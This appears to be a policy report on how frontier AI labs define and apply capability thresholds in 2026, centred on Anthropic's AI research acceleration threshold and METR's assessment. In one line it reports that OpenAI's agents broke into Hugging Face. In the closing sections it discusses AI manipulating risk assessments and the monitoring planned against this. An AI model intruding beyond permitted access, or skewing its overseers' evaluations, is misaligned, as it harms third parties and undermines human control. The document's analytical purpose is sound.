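Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 in September. It asked experts to rate the model's help on a scale from 0 (no better than a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). The biologists' median was 2. Two chemists compared the model to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it 0. No expert has yet given any model a 4. This rating comes fairly close to an indicator for CB-2, although the experts disagree a lot, which a single number doesn't show.

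Anthropic also repeated the crop exercise with five teams. The specialists did slightly better, but graders couldn't reliably tell which plans were theirs. With so few teams, the reversal since June may be due to chance. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an independent assessment, finds that Anthropic's conclusion rests mostly on exercises like these, which depend heavily on human participants. Such exercises are closer to the real danger than a multiple-choice test, but outsiders would struggle to repeat them.

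### OpenAI's cyber ratings

Cyber capabilities are easier to demonstrate than weapons capabilities. Testers can give a model a simulated network or real software and see whether it breaks in. Such a test can be much closer to a real attack than any safe test of weapon-making is to making a weapon.

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the High level for cyber capability if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale cyberattacks, for instance by automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. It reaches the Critical level if it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a broad goal. Both levels are defined in words, so OpenAI has to decide what counts as "many" and "well-defended".

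In February 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, as High for cyber capability. It did so as a precaution, much as Anthropic does with CB-1. The rating triggered the safeguards that OpenAI had set out for High cyber models ten months earlier.

The Critical rating of GPT-6 Astra on 1 September was a stronger claim. It affected how OpenAI could train and use Astra internally as well as how it could release the model, but this time OpenAI had not specified the safeguards in advance.

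OpenAI's agents had already broken into Hugging Face that summer. This was evidence of cyber capability from outside any planned test. A real break-in is more convincing than a test score, but a threshold should ideally give warning before one happens.

Anthropic restricted Mythos 5 partly because of its cyber skills, although its Responsible Scaling Policy has no cyber threshold. Fable 5 routes cyber requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. A company can evidently impose such limits without a rating, but OpenAI's ratings at least show outsiders that the company thinks a model has passed a particular threshold.

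### Would a number be better?

xAI has used numbers. According to the Future of Life Institute, its August 2025 policy required a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. For loss of control, the model had to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure.

Anyone with the results can check whether a model met these limits, but it is less clear whether meeting them makes anyone safer. The biology figure measures how often a model answers forbidden questions, not how dangerous its answers are, so a weak model that answers every question would fail even though a highly capable one that refuses 96% of them would pass. An attacker can also try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting an answer, 20 attempts would give a 64% chance of at least one. Real attempts aren't independent,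 but repeated attempts still improve the attacker's chances.

The Future of Life Institute objects that xAI does not tie its numbers to any threat scenario or to particular safeguards. This is a serious problem because neither figure determines what the company must do next. Outsiders also can't fully check the biology figure, because the questions come from an internal xAI benchmark.

Anthropic's description of CB-2 matches the harm much more closely. Its weakness is that Anthropic wrote the description, chose the evidence, rewrote the description, and then decided that a borderline model fell just outside it. Each step may have been reasonable, but outsiders have no fixed standard for challenging the result.

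A company could use both by keeping the description as the threshold, publishing a cut-off for each test before running it, and promising to explain any decision that goes against the scores. Anthropic's explanation of the 0.77 score is a good model. The company disclosed that the score had dropped below the cut-off and explained why it thought the drop was unimportant, so readers can disagree with its reasoning.

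### Why Anthropic dropped fixed tests and buffers

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, was closer to the numerical approach. It named some tests in advance and required a safety buffer, which meant that tests had to show that even a model built with six times as much effective compute would stay below the threshold. Effective compute combines computing power with improvements in training methods. The company could then test again at four times the effective compute and still have some room for error.

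Anthropic removed the requirements for board approval of tests and a sixfold buffer in October 2024. It argued that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them in advance, and that the science of evaluation was too immature to determine how large a buffer should be. Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer. It had relied on observations and rough predictions instead, which it thought posed minimal risk at the time.

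The argument about tests is largely sound. By 2026 the test with images no longer distinguished between models, and Anthropic now distrusts the gene-synthesis test, so a policy that depended on either would now be out of date. This is a reason to update tests often, but a company can do that and still publish each cut-off before it sees the score.

The argument about buffers is weaker. If nobody can predict how quickly a model will approach a threshold, a careful company should act earlier, even if it has to guess how much earlier. The EU's Code of Practice expects signatories to include safety margins for this kind of uncertainty.

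Anthropic's 2024 policy kept a looser version of the idea by requiring an affirmative case that a model was "sufficiently far" from each threshold. Mythos 5, which Anthropic placed near the border of CB-2, would have had trouble meeting that standard. By June 2026, Anthropic only had to say whether it believed the model had crossed the threshold.

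## How do the frameworks define the point at which AI speeds up AI research?

A threshold for AI research can't work quite like one for weapons, because the main user of the dangerous capability is the company that built the model, and faster research doesn't directly hurt anyone. The worry is a feedback loop in which each model helps to build a better one. OpenAI warned of this loop in its first Preparedness Framework in 2023, according to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*.

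A company can look for the start of this loop in what its models can do or in how fast they are improving. Capability is a leading indicator, because a model must be able to speed up research before it does so. It gives more warning than the pace of progress, a lagging indicator that has already changed by the time anyone measures it, but assessing capability depends more on judgement.

| Framework | What it looks for | Leading or lagging? |
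|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 3.4, substitution test | Models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers, at up to five times the cost | Leading |
| Anthropic 3.4, acceleration test | AI progress at double the earlier rate, plausibly because of automation | Lagging if Anthropic observes it, leading if it expects it |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 | The ability to speed up AI research, at High and Critical levels | Mainly leading |
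| Google DeepMind | Acceleration and automation of AI research | Automation is leading; acceleration could be either |
| Microsoft | AI research, as part of advanced autonomy | Leading |
| Amazon | Automated AI research | Leading |

Meta's policy has no threshold for AI research. xAI may publish the share of its code that is written by AI, but no level of that share requires the company to act.

### Anthropic's two tests

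Meeting either test is enough to reach Anthropic's threshold. The substitution test requires its models to be able to do the work of its "entire set" of researchers and engineers at competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as "within a factor of 5". Suppose a company employs 300 such people at a cost of $150 million a year. Its models would pass if they could do all the work for up to $750 million a year, even if the company kept all its staff, but not if they could do the work of only 290 people. The policy doesn't specify which costs count, such as whether they include the chips that run the experiments.

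This test may give little warning, even though it is formally a leading indicator. A model that could do everyone's job would probably already have been speeding up research for some time.

The acceleration test is for what Anthropic calls "dramatic acceleration". It has three parts:

- Anthropic observes or expects double the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities.
- It is plausible that the doubling is substantially due to the automation of research or engineering, and not to more staff, more computing power or a general rise in productivity.
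- If the trend continues, even greater acceleration seems likely.

The word "expect" allows Anthropic to act before the pace has doubled, but the policy doesn't specify how far ahead the company should look. A company that expects a doubling next month and one that expects it in four years could both claim to meet this part of the policy. Anthropic's November filing, which Zinner quotes, relied on what the company expected rather than what it had observed from its current models.

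### Why double the rate means 81-fold

AI progress compounds, so doubling its rate more than doubles the yearly gain. Anthropic gives an example in which computing power grows 3-fold in a year and efficiency improvements make each unit of it 3 times as useful, so effective compute grows 9-fold. Two years at that rate give 9 × 9 = 81-fold growth, so to double the rate, a company would have to achieve 81-fold growth in one year.

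In this example, doubling the overall rate of progress requires tripling the rate of efficiency gains, because AI researchers can find better training methods but can't easily increase the supply of chips. If computing power still grows only 3-fold in a year, efficiency must supply the remaining 27-fold gain, which would normally take three years.

### Why doubling productivity need not double progress

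Anthropic also warns that doubling the rate of progress is not the same as doubling researchers' productivity. Suppose a typical research project at Larkfield takes four weeks of staff work and six weeks of waiting for training runs. An AI model that makes the staff twice as fast cuts the project from ten weeks to eight, so Larkfield finishes 25% more projects in a year. Even if the staff's work took no time, Larkfield would finish only 67% more.

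If efficiency improves in proportion to the number of finished projects, the yearly gain from research rises from 3-fold to about 3.9-fold. Combined with the usual 3-fold growth in computing power, the total gain is about 12-fold, far less than 81-fold.

Extra projects may also be worth less than earlier ones, because researchers tend to try the most promising ideas first. But faster researchers might shorten the six weeks of waiting by finding ways to learn the same thing from smaller experiments, and then productivity would matter more than this example suggests.

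Employees' estimates of their own productivity can greatly overstate a company's rate of progress, as figures for Anthropic show. The Indian Express reports in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that staff using the company's most capable internal model estimated they were around 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving at 1.9 times their rate before October 2025. The comparison is rough, because the first figure comes from informal polls and interviews, and the second isn't measured against a world without AI.

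### How the wording changed

Anthropic's 2023 policy had a threshold for self-copying but none for AI research. The company has since added one and rewritten it several times:

- In October 2024, version 2.0 added a threshold for AI that can significantly advance AI development. The old threshold for self-copying became a checkpoint, which called for more testing and faster preparation of safeguards.
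- In March 2025, version 2.1 split the research threshold in two. A model would reach AI R&D-4 if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic, and AI R&D-5 if it could cause dramatic acceleration.
- In February 2026, version 3.0 kept only the upper level. A model would reach it if it could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year".
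- In April 2026, version 3.1 introduced the two current tests. The acceleration test compared progress with the rate that Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI.
- In July 2026, version 3.4 added a second comparison, with the fastest sustained progress that Anthropic had observed without such help, over at least three generations of models.

Anthropic gave the most explicit calculation, for its AI R&D-5 threshold. In version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, it estimated that between 2018 and 2024 computing power grew 4.2-fold a year, better algorithms contributed another 2.8-fold and improvements after the main training contributed 3-fold. Multiplied together, these come to about 35-fold a year, or roughly 1,000-fold over two years. A model would therefore reach AI R&D-5 if Anthropic observed or projected 1,000-fold growth in one year in the effective compute of the world's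 most capable model.

The threshold is less precise than it looks because its last factor was an informal estimate. If that factor had been 2 instead of 3, the threshold would have been about 550-fold.

The 2025 policy also set a series of capability levels. The lowest was the checkpoint, which by then meant doing a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. A model that didn't reach it was considered below both research thresholds. The next level, AI R&D-4, required tighter security and a written case that Anthropic had dealt with the risks from misaligned models. Version 3.0 removed the lower levels for AI research, although its separate threshold for sabotage covered some of what AI R&D-4 had.

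Anthropic issued *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) because readers could interpret "compress two years" in version 3.0 as doubling either the progress of AI or the productivity of researchers. Anthropic said it had meant the progress of AI. It called the update minor, but version 3.1 also replaced a fixed historical baseline with an estimate of what would have happened without AI, which nobody can observe.

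### What changed in July 2026

The second comparison in version 3.4 determines the outcome when AI greatly speeds up research but overall progress isn't getting faster. Suppose Larkfield tracks its models with a capability index, which combines many test scores into one figure, and a steady rise on the index means steady progress. Its models gained 10 points a year in its best years before AI helped much. They gain 10 again this year, but Larkfield estimates they would have gained only 4 without AI.

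Larkfield's progress is 2.5 times what it would have been without AI, which satisfies the comparison in version 3.1. Version 3.4 also requires double the best earlier rate, which would be 20 points, and Larkfield falls well short of that.

Version 3.4 also requires that a continuing trend "seems likely to lead" to greater acceleration, whereas version 3.1 required only that it "could". Both changes make the threshold harder to reach.

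#### The case for the exclusion

Anthropic wants the threshold to capture "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement", the point at which AI begins to improve itself at a rapidly increasing pace. It argues that if progress has been steady because help from AI keeps making up for a slowdown elsewhere, the best guess may be that progress will stay steady, so the threshold shouldn't be triggered.

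The change also makes the test depend less on guesswork. Larkfield can calculate from its records that its models gained 10 points, but the 4 points they would have gained without AI is an estimate, and two careful researchers might say 3 and 7. Anthropic has the same difficulty. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that AI is speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much", in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

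The actual pace of AI progress also determines how much time safety researchers, governments and everyone else have between one generation of models and the next. If models improve no faster than before, that time doesn't get shorter.

#### The case against it

Anthropic's argument depends on the slowdown lasting. Suppose Larkfield's progress without AI fell from 10 points a year to 4 because of a chip shortage. When the shortage ends, it returns to 10. If AI still multiplies progress by 2.5, Larkfield's models now gain 25 points a year, and the company passes the 20-point mark almost at once. AI was already multiplying progress by 2.5 during the shortage, but the threshold didn't reveal this because the models were gaining only 10 points a year. If progress slowed instead because researchers were running out of good ideas, the slowdown might well persist, and Anthropic would be right. A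 company therefore needs to know why its progress without AI has slowed, which may be even harder to establish than how much it has slowed.

The exclusion also fits poorly with the safeguards that Anthropic recommends at this threshold. One is that analyses of threats from AI should meet very high standards of evidence, because by then AI systems may be doing much of the research behind a company's risk assessments and could manipulate it. That danger depends on how much of the work AI does, so it would be just as real at Larkfield, where progress is steady, as at a company whose rate of progress has doubled. Anthropic's separate threshold for misaligned AI covers some of the same danger at any pace, but with weaker versions of these measures.

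A company also creates a problem of trust when it redefines a threshold as its models approach it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz expects any frontier lab to change or otherwise ignore a threshold that its model technically crosses in a seemingly harmless way. He would prefer companies to honour thresholds even when they think a case shouldn't count. His complaint is about labs in general, but steady progress with heavy help from AI is the kind of case he describes.

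The exclusion makes sense for detecting a runaway loop, and the substitution test would still catch a company that had automated everything at a steady pace. The weakness is that Anthropic has no lower threshold for companies like Larkfield. Anthropic has written in its policy since version 3.0 that it "may be sensible" to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding safeguards, but it had not added any as of version 3.4.

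### One company, several answers

Suppose that Larkfield has the world's most capable model, that its 10 points a year also matches average progress from 2018 to 2024, and that the model can do everything a junior researcher does but can't replace the senior ones. The frameworks give different answers about the same company:

- It has passed Anthropic's 2025 checkpoint, because the model can handle software tasks that take an expert a working day.
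- It has reached AI R&D-4, because the model can do an entry-level researcher's job.
- It has not reached AI R&D-5, because progress is no faster than it was between 2018 and 2024.
- Under version 3.0, it has not reached the threshold as Anthropic later explained it, but a reader who took the wording to mean researchers' productivity might think it had.
- Under version 3.1, it has more than doubled the rate it would expect without AI. Whether it has crossed the threshold depends on whether the trend could lead to greater acceleration.
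- Under version 3.4, it fails both tests.
- OpenAI's levels concern a model's ability to speed up research, so steady progress would not rule out a High rating. The same goes for Microsoft and Amazon.
- At Google DeepMind, the model might come close to a level for automation without reaching one for acceleration.

Conversely, thresholds based on jobs can miss a company whose AI speeds up research without replacing anyone. For example, a competitor's model might be very good at making experiments run faster but very bad at choosing them or interpreting the results. It can't do even a junior researcher's whole job, so it hasn't reached AI R&D-4. But if the competitor's models gain 22 points this year, compared with an estimated 11 without AI and 10 in its best earlier years, and further acceleration seems likely, the competitor has crossed Anthropic's current threshold.

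### What a company would have to measure and publish

| Definition | What the company must measure or estimate | What it has committed to publish |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, substitution | Whether models could do every researcher's and engineer's job, and at what cost | Test results and its conclusion, in a Risk Report |
| Anthropic, acceleration | Current and expected progress, the best earlier rate, the rate without AI, and how much of the change is due to automation | Test results and its conclusion, but none of these rates specifically |
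| OpenAI, self-improvement | How far a model could speed up AI research | Capability evaluations, at major deployments |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration and automation | What a model could do, and possibly its effect on the pace | An aim to inform governments of material, unmitigated risks |
| Microsoft, advanced autonomy | How capable a model is of autonomous work, including AI research | The risk level and information about evaluations |
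| Amazon, automated AI research | Whether a model could automate AI research | Information about safety evaluations, at launch |

Anthropic's acceleration test needs the most data, and several of its terms are open to interpretation. The policy doesn't name an index for overall capabilities, and different indices could show different rates of progress. AI tools also entered research gradually, so Anthropic must decide which past generations of models it built without significant help from them. Including later, faster generations in the baseline makes the threshold harder to reach.

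The current pace is uncertain, even though it is the easiest part to measure. METR estimated that the pace had increased by a factor of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express, so roughly a year of test scores was not enough to determine whether it had doubled. The cause is even harder to determine. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez reports METR's best guess that about 80% of the speed-up came from AI, and says Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind it.

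Anthropic gave METR this access voluntarily. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) reports that the company redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could help other developers go faster. That is a reasonable concern, since explaining what speeds up AI research also shows others how to do it. But the redactions mean that outsiders may learn that Anthropic has crossed its threshold without seeing the figures they need to check the claim.

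## Did Anthropic cross its AI research threshold in 2026?

Anthropic said in a stock-market filing on 10 November 2026 that it had met its AI research threshold because of what it expected from future models. Researchers disagree about whether the progress its models had already made was enough to meet the threshold, which requires the rate of progress to double. The best public estimate is 1.9 times the earlier rate, but it is so uncertain that the true figure could be well above or below 2.

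### What Anthropic reported in August

Anthropic's first Risk Report, in February, had argued that automated research posed very little risk. In a review published in May, METR (2026) agreed with this conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Some of it came from a small staff survey, in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. METR also objected that AI could speed up research a great deal before automating all of it, which Anthropic had overlooked. It asked Anthropic for evidence that would give earlier warning.

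The second Risk Report came out on 14 August and described the situation on 15 July, the longest gap that Anthropic's policy allows. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "low", but with noticeably less conviction. Its models had saturated its best tests of research tasks, so the company had to depend more on estimates of how fast its research was going. It wrote that Claude produced a "large majority" of the code merged into its production software (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026) and that AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

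Anthropic was fairly confident that something other than AI had sped up its progress in 2025. It also believed its models had been a key factor in keeping progress fast since then, according to Zinner.

In the private version of the report, Anthropic was less sure that it was below the threshold of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a central estimate just under 2, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". The public version gave only the conclusion that the factor was below 2.

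METR read both versions and published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on 5 November 2026. METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. These findings are compatible because the threshold is what METR calls an "early warning threshold", which a company should expect to cross before the danger is high.

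METR used figures from the private report to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. Brinsa reports that METR suggested "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The criticism is fair, because nobody can measure the speed of research to within 2%, so the evidence can't support the distinction that "less than two" implies. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Even so, Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the company had not crossed the threshold by 15 July.

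### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The review was part of a larger assessment, published by METR the same day, of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The assessors held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic also showed them scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

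METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of a capability index by the research group Epoch AI. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the earlier rate.

The result changes with the models included and the method of analysis, as Bot Mutiny and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) report:

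| Basis of the estimate | Recent progress as a multiple of the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, without the newest unreleased ones (system card for Claude Haiku 5.5) | 1.7 |
| Anthropic's models, with the newest unreleased ones (METR's main estimate) | 1.9 |
| METR's estimate under alternative choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement, which also draws on redacted evidence | About 2, but possibly nearer 1.3 or 3 |

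METR limited its overall judgement to "well-specified tasks", meaning those that a program or a language model can grade. Most, but not all, of its staff on the project thought that Anthropic's progress had probably doubled, according to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German repost of METR's summary.

#### How much of the speed-up came from AI?

METR's best guess, based on indirect evidence, was that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. It ruled out one alternative explanation, that Anthropic had started to increase its training compute faster than before. It also interviewed staff, who described large benefits from AI, mostly from using it as an assistant rather than leaving it to do research alone. METR thought other factors had probably helped start the acceleration in late 2025, but that AI's share had grown since. Anthropic redacted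 much of the rest of the reasoning, so readers can't tell why METR chose 80% instead of, say, 60%.

Anthropic's staff gave a much higher figure, about 12-fold, for their own productivity in informal Slack polls. That was double what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express.

Infobae reports that METR treated these polls as very weak evidence. Staff had answered with little effort, and a gain for one person is not the same as a gain for the whole company.

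People may also overestimate what the extra speed is worth. In METR's own survey, published in May (METR, 2026), respondents said AI made them 3 times as fast, at the median, but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR had expected such a difference. AI makes it easy to do things that were not worth doing before, such as making a fifth version of a chart, and these are worth less than the time they would have taken without AI.

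### Three versions of a warning to investors

Before METR published its assessment, Anthropic had already begun to warn investors. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and in just over two weeks it filed three versions of its prospectus, the document that describes a company and its risks to potential buyers. Zinner compared them:

- On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its development until after it had happened.
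- On 2 November, it added that this had already occurred in the past. The amended prospectus also stated that Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold.
- On 10 November, it announced "a determination that we have met this threshold". It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". It also removed a sentence stating that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

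The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, seems to contradict the last of these. Anthropic wrote there that it did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and that the model did not seem close to being able to replace all the company's researchers and engineers. But the card covers one model, while the filing concerns the direction of the company's research as a whole, so both statements can be true, as Zinner points out.

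The filing was a strange place to announce the determination. Zinner found no separate notice of it in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, where the latest dated entry was still the August Risk Report. Anyone who followed the company only through its safety documents could have read the Mythos 5.2 card and concluded that Anthropic had still not crossed the threshold.

Anthropic also left out most of the information a reader would need to evaluate the determination. It did not identify the future models, or say how much acceleration it expected from them or when. It said that it was still assessing the data and "evaluating the implications", and that further reports would follow.

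### Why the same data can support different answers

#### The baseline

METR lists its choice of baseline as a reason it might be overstating the acceleration. It compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, and if progress was unusually slow in those months, the acceleration would look larger than it should.

For example, suppose the index rose by 10 points a year in the earlier period and by 19 points in the past year, which gives METR's factor of 1.9. If bad luck or poor test preparation held back the earlier models, and a more typical rate would have been 13 points a year, the factor falls to about 1.5. The estimate of 1.4 for models from all developers could be a sign of such a problem. METR says this estimate may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its progress, or because its models are less tuned to tests than its competitors' models.

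The baseline could also be too high, because AI was already helping Anthropic's researchers in 2025 and the policy requires a comparison with progress made without significant AI help. Removing the later months from the baseline might lower it and push the factor above 2.

The policy also requires double the rate that Anthropic would expect today without AI, which can be roughly estimated using METR's 80% figure. Anthropic's actual rate is 1.9 times the old rate, an increase of 0.9. If AI caused 80% of that increase, or 0.72, the rate without AI would be about 1.18 times the old rate. The actual rate is about 1.6 times that, so on these figures Anthropic falls short on both comparisons. However, the calculation assumes that AI's contribution to the old rate was negligible and that progress without AI would not have slowed. METR's interviews and surveys suggested a larger effect, with AI roughly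 doubling the pace.

#### Unreleased models

METR included three models that Anthropic had not released, known as Models 2, 3 and 4. Anthropic finished training them between July and October, according to The Indian Express. Adding unreleased models raises the estimate from 1.7 to 1.9.

The internal models also change the shape of the trend. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that they rule out the view that Anthropic made one big jump with Mythos and otherwise improved at its usual pace, but concedes that this was a valid reading of the public data.

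Counting the internal models seems right, because Anthropic's researchers use them and the threshold concerns the company's research. But nobody outside the company can then reproduce the estimate. A company that released its models more slowly would appear to outsiders to be progressing more slowly, even if its research had not changed.

#### "Observe or expect"

Under the policy, Anthropic meets the threshold if it either observes a doubling or expects one. An evaluator with enough access can examine the records to check whether progress had doubled by July, but the determination of 10 November depends partly on a forecast.

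Anthropic has good reason to use forecasts, since by its own account it has already missed one acceleration while it was happening.

The forecast was modest, because if progress is already at 1.9 times the old rate, it needs to increase only slightly to reach 2. METR found no evidence of a major bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in that finding because its understanding changed several times during the assessment. It also saw signs that AI systems working fully autonomously would soon contribute more.

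But this reasoning makes the timing harder to explain. In August, Anthropic's private estimate was just under 2, and it was training more capable models. A company that took "expect" seriously could probably have made the same determination then. Because the policy sets no time limit or level of confidence for the forecast, Anthropic had a lot of freedom to choose the date.

#### Redacted evidence

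The public part of METR's report relies heavily on AECI because Anthropic redacted most of the stronger evidence, including some of what matters most for the threshold. The redacted forecasts for future models would help outsiders judge whether Anthropic's expectation was reasonable, and the redacted analysis of possible bottlenecks would help them judge whether progress will keep accelerating.

Access to all the evidence might not have settled the question. METR said much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. METR published a table of the important pieces of evidence it had to leave out.

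In the statement that ETV Bharat reproduced, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check and called them a trade-off the company was still weighing. He was worried about helping other developers go faster, and he also cited commercial sensitivity, which would apply equally to harmless information.

### Did Anthropic cross the line earlier, or not at all?

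Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by the time METR published. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report. According to her, METR found that progress was about twice as fast as before and that AI was the main reason it was still so fast, which is what the policy describes.

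She then works out how much AI must be helping researchers for this to be true. She estimates that if training compute grows no faster than before, methods must improve 2 to 3 times as fast.

Finding better methods in turn takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter equally, which in a standard economic model means that output grows with the square root of labour if computing power stays fixed. Tripling output would then take nine times as much labour, so the range of 2 to 3 for output becomes 4 to 9 for labour.

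She raises the figure to about 10, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so each new improvement takes more work to find. She finds it surprising that this is close to the 12-fold productivity that staff reported. She compares a tenfold gain to putting every researcher in a bubble where ten days pass for each day outside. It would be worth more than hiring ten times as many people, because they would get in each other's way.

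The match depends on the assumption about labour and computing power, which weakens it as support. If labour mattered more, with an exponent of 0.7 instead of 0.5, tripling output would take only about 5 times as much work. With an exponent of 0.3, it would take about 39 times as much. Cotra says her estimate is very uncertain. Still, it shows that anyone who accepts METR's doubling and attributes it mostly to AI should also accept that researchers are getting far more than twice as much done.

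In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* used similar reasoning to reach the opposite conclusion. Anthropic had reported a fourfold gain in productivity from an earlier Mythos model. The post argued that, taken literally, this meant Anthropic would be indifferent between using its AI and having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, in meetings as well as in coding. It called such a gain very unlikely, and argued that if it were real, powerful AI would be much closer than most people thought.

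METR's assessment makes that scepticism harder to maintain. Mowshowitz notes that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Their surprise makes the result somewhat more credible, since METR was not trying to confirm what it already believed. Mowshowitz himself thinks the acceleration was obvious beforehand.

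*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* objects to tests in general, arguing that they favour tasks with a clear right answer and therefore exaggerate what AI can do in real work. It cites internal data from OpenAI and Google showing that AI completes much shorter tasks than the best-known forecasts imply. At OpenAI, the length of real tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than those forecasts predicted.

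This matters because Anthropic's threshold concerns "overall" capabilities, while METR's judgement covers only well-specified tasks. Models could improve twice as fast at fixing bugs when a program can check the fix, but no faster than before at deciding which experiments are worth running. The essay uses almost no data from Anthropic, because the company has not published comparable figures. It gives a reason to doubt the measure, but can't rule out that Anthropic's progress has doubled. METR also considered this bias, as well as the opposite possibility that AECI understates progress, since its growth has sometimes been slower than growth in real-world effects.

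The public evidence suggests that Anthropic was very close to the threshold by October, but isn't enough to tell with confidence whether it had crossed it. The company's determination is reasonable because the policy counts expectations. The claim that it had already observed a doubling is plausible, but depends on rounding 1.9 up to 2 and accepting a baseline that METR itself questions.

### What did the determination change?

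Zinner describes several measures that Anthropic's policy calls for once the threshold is met. Anthropic plans to record critical AI development work and have AI search the records for security threats and worrying behaviour by staff or AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic checks of its models' alignment, and internal tests that find jailbreaks better than its bug bounty does. Its Risk Reports should describe progress on these measures. Meeting the threshold did not automatically require Anthropic to stop training or releasing models, and the stricter industry-wide recommendations remain optional.

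Anthropic warned in its filing that as AI does more of the work, the company "may lose visibility across certain processes", which could become difficult for people to understand or control. The central records address this danger, but they were less far along than Anthropic's jailbreak tests. Under its Frontier Safety Roadmap, the company was not aiming to have the records until 1 January 2027, seven weeks after it announced that it had met the threshold.

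The policy's duty to delay could also have become relevant, because it can apply when Anthropic is about to build a highly capable model, and the company had just based its determination on future models. But the duty also depends on how capable and how safe competitors' models are. The filing is vague about the future models, so outsiders can't easily tell whether Anthropic was close to having this duty.

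On 30 November, Anthropic said it would delay the start of training for its next frontier model from November to January to improve safety. The delay was voluntary, so it is not evidence that the threshold can make Anthropic slow down, although the determination twenty days earlier may well have influenced the decision.

At twice the old rate of progress, a two-month delay postpones about as much improvement as a four-month delay would have before October 2025. But researchers can still use their existing models while a training run is delayed. If they spend those two months finding better training methods, the model they start training in January could be more capable than the one they would have started in November.

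## What do companies publish about automation without having promised to?

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Its policy does not require it to publish this figure, which came out two months before the company said it had met its AI research threshold. OpenAI and Google have also voluntarily published figures on how much of their work AI does. No framework appears to require any of the three companies to publish its figures again, keep using the same counting method, or disclose unfavorable results.

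### Anthropic's automation index

The 26% comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the post that introduced its R&D Automation Index. The index rates work on a scale that Epoch AI developed, from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without people. The top three levels, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, are:

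- AL3 ("collaborates"): AI does large parts of a task under close human direction.
- AL4 ("leads"): AI completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises.
- AL5: AI finds a problem, decides what to do about it, then develops, tests and deploys the solution with no human involvement.

Anthropic rated more than 90% of its AI research at AL3 or above in August, and none at AL5. So Claude was still collaborating under close direction on most of the work.

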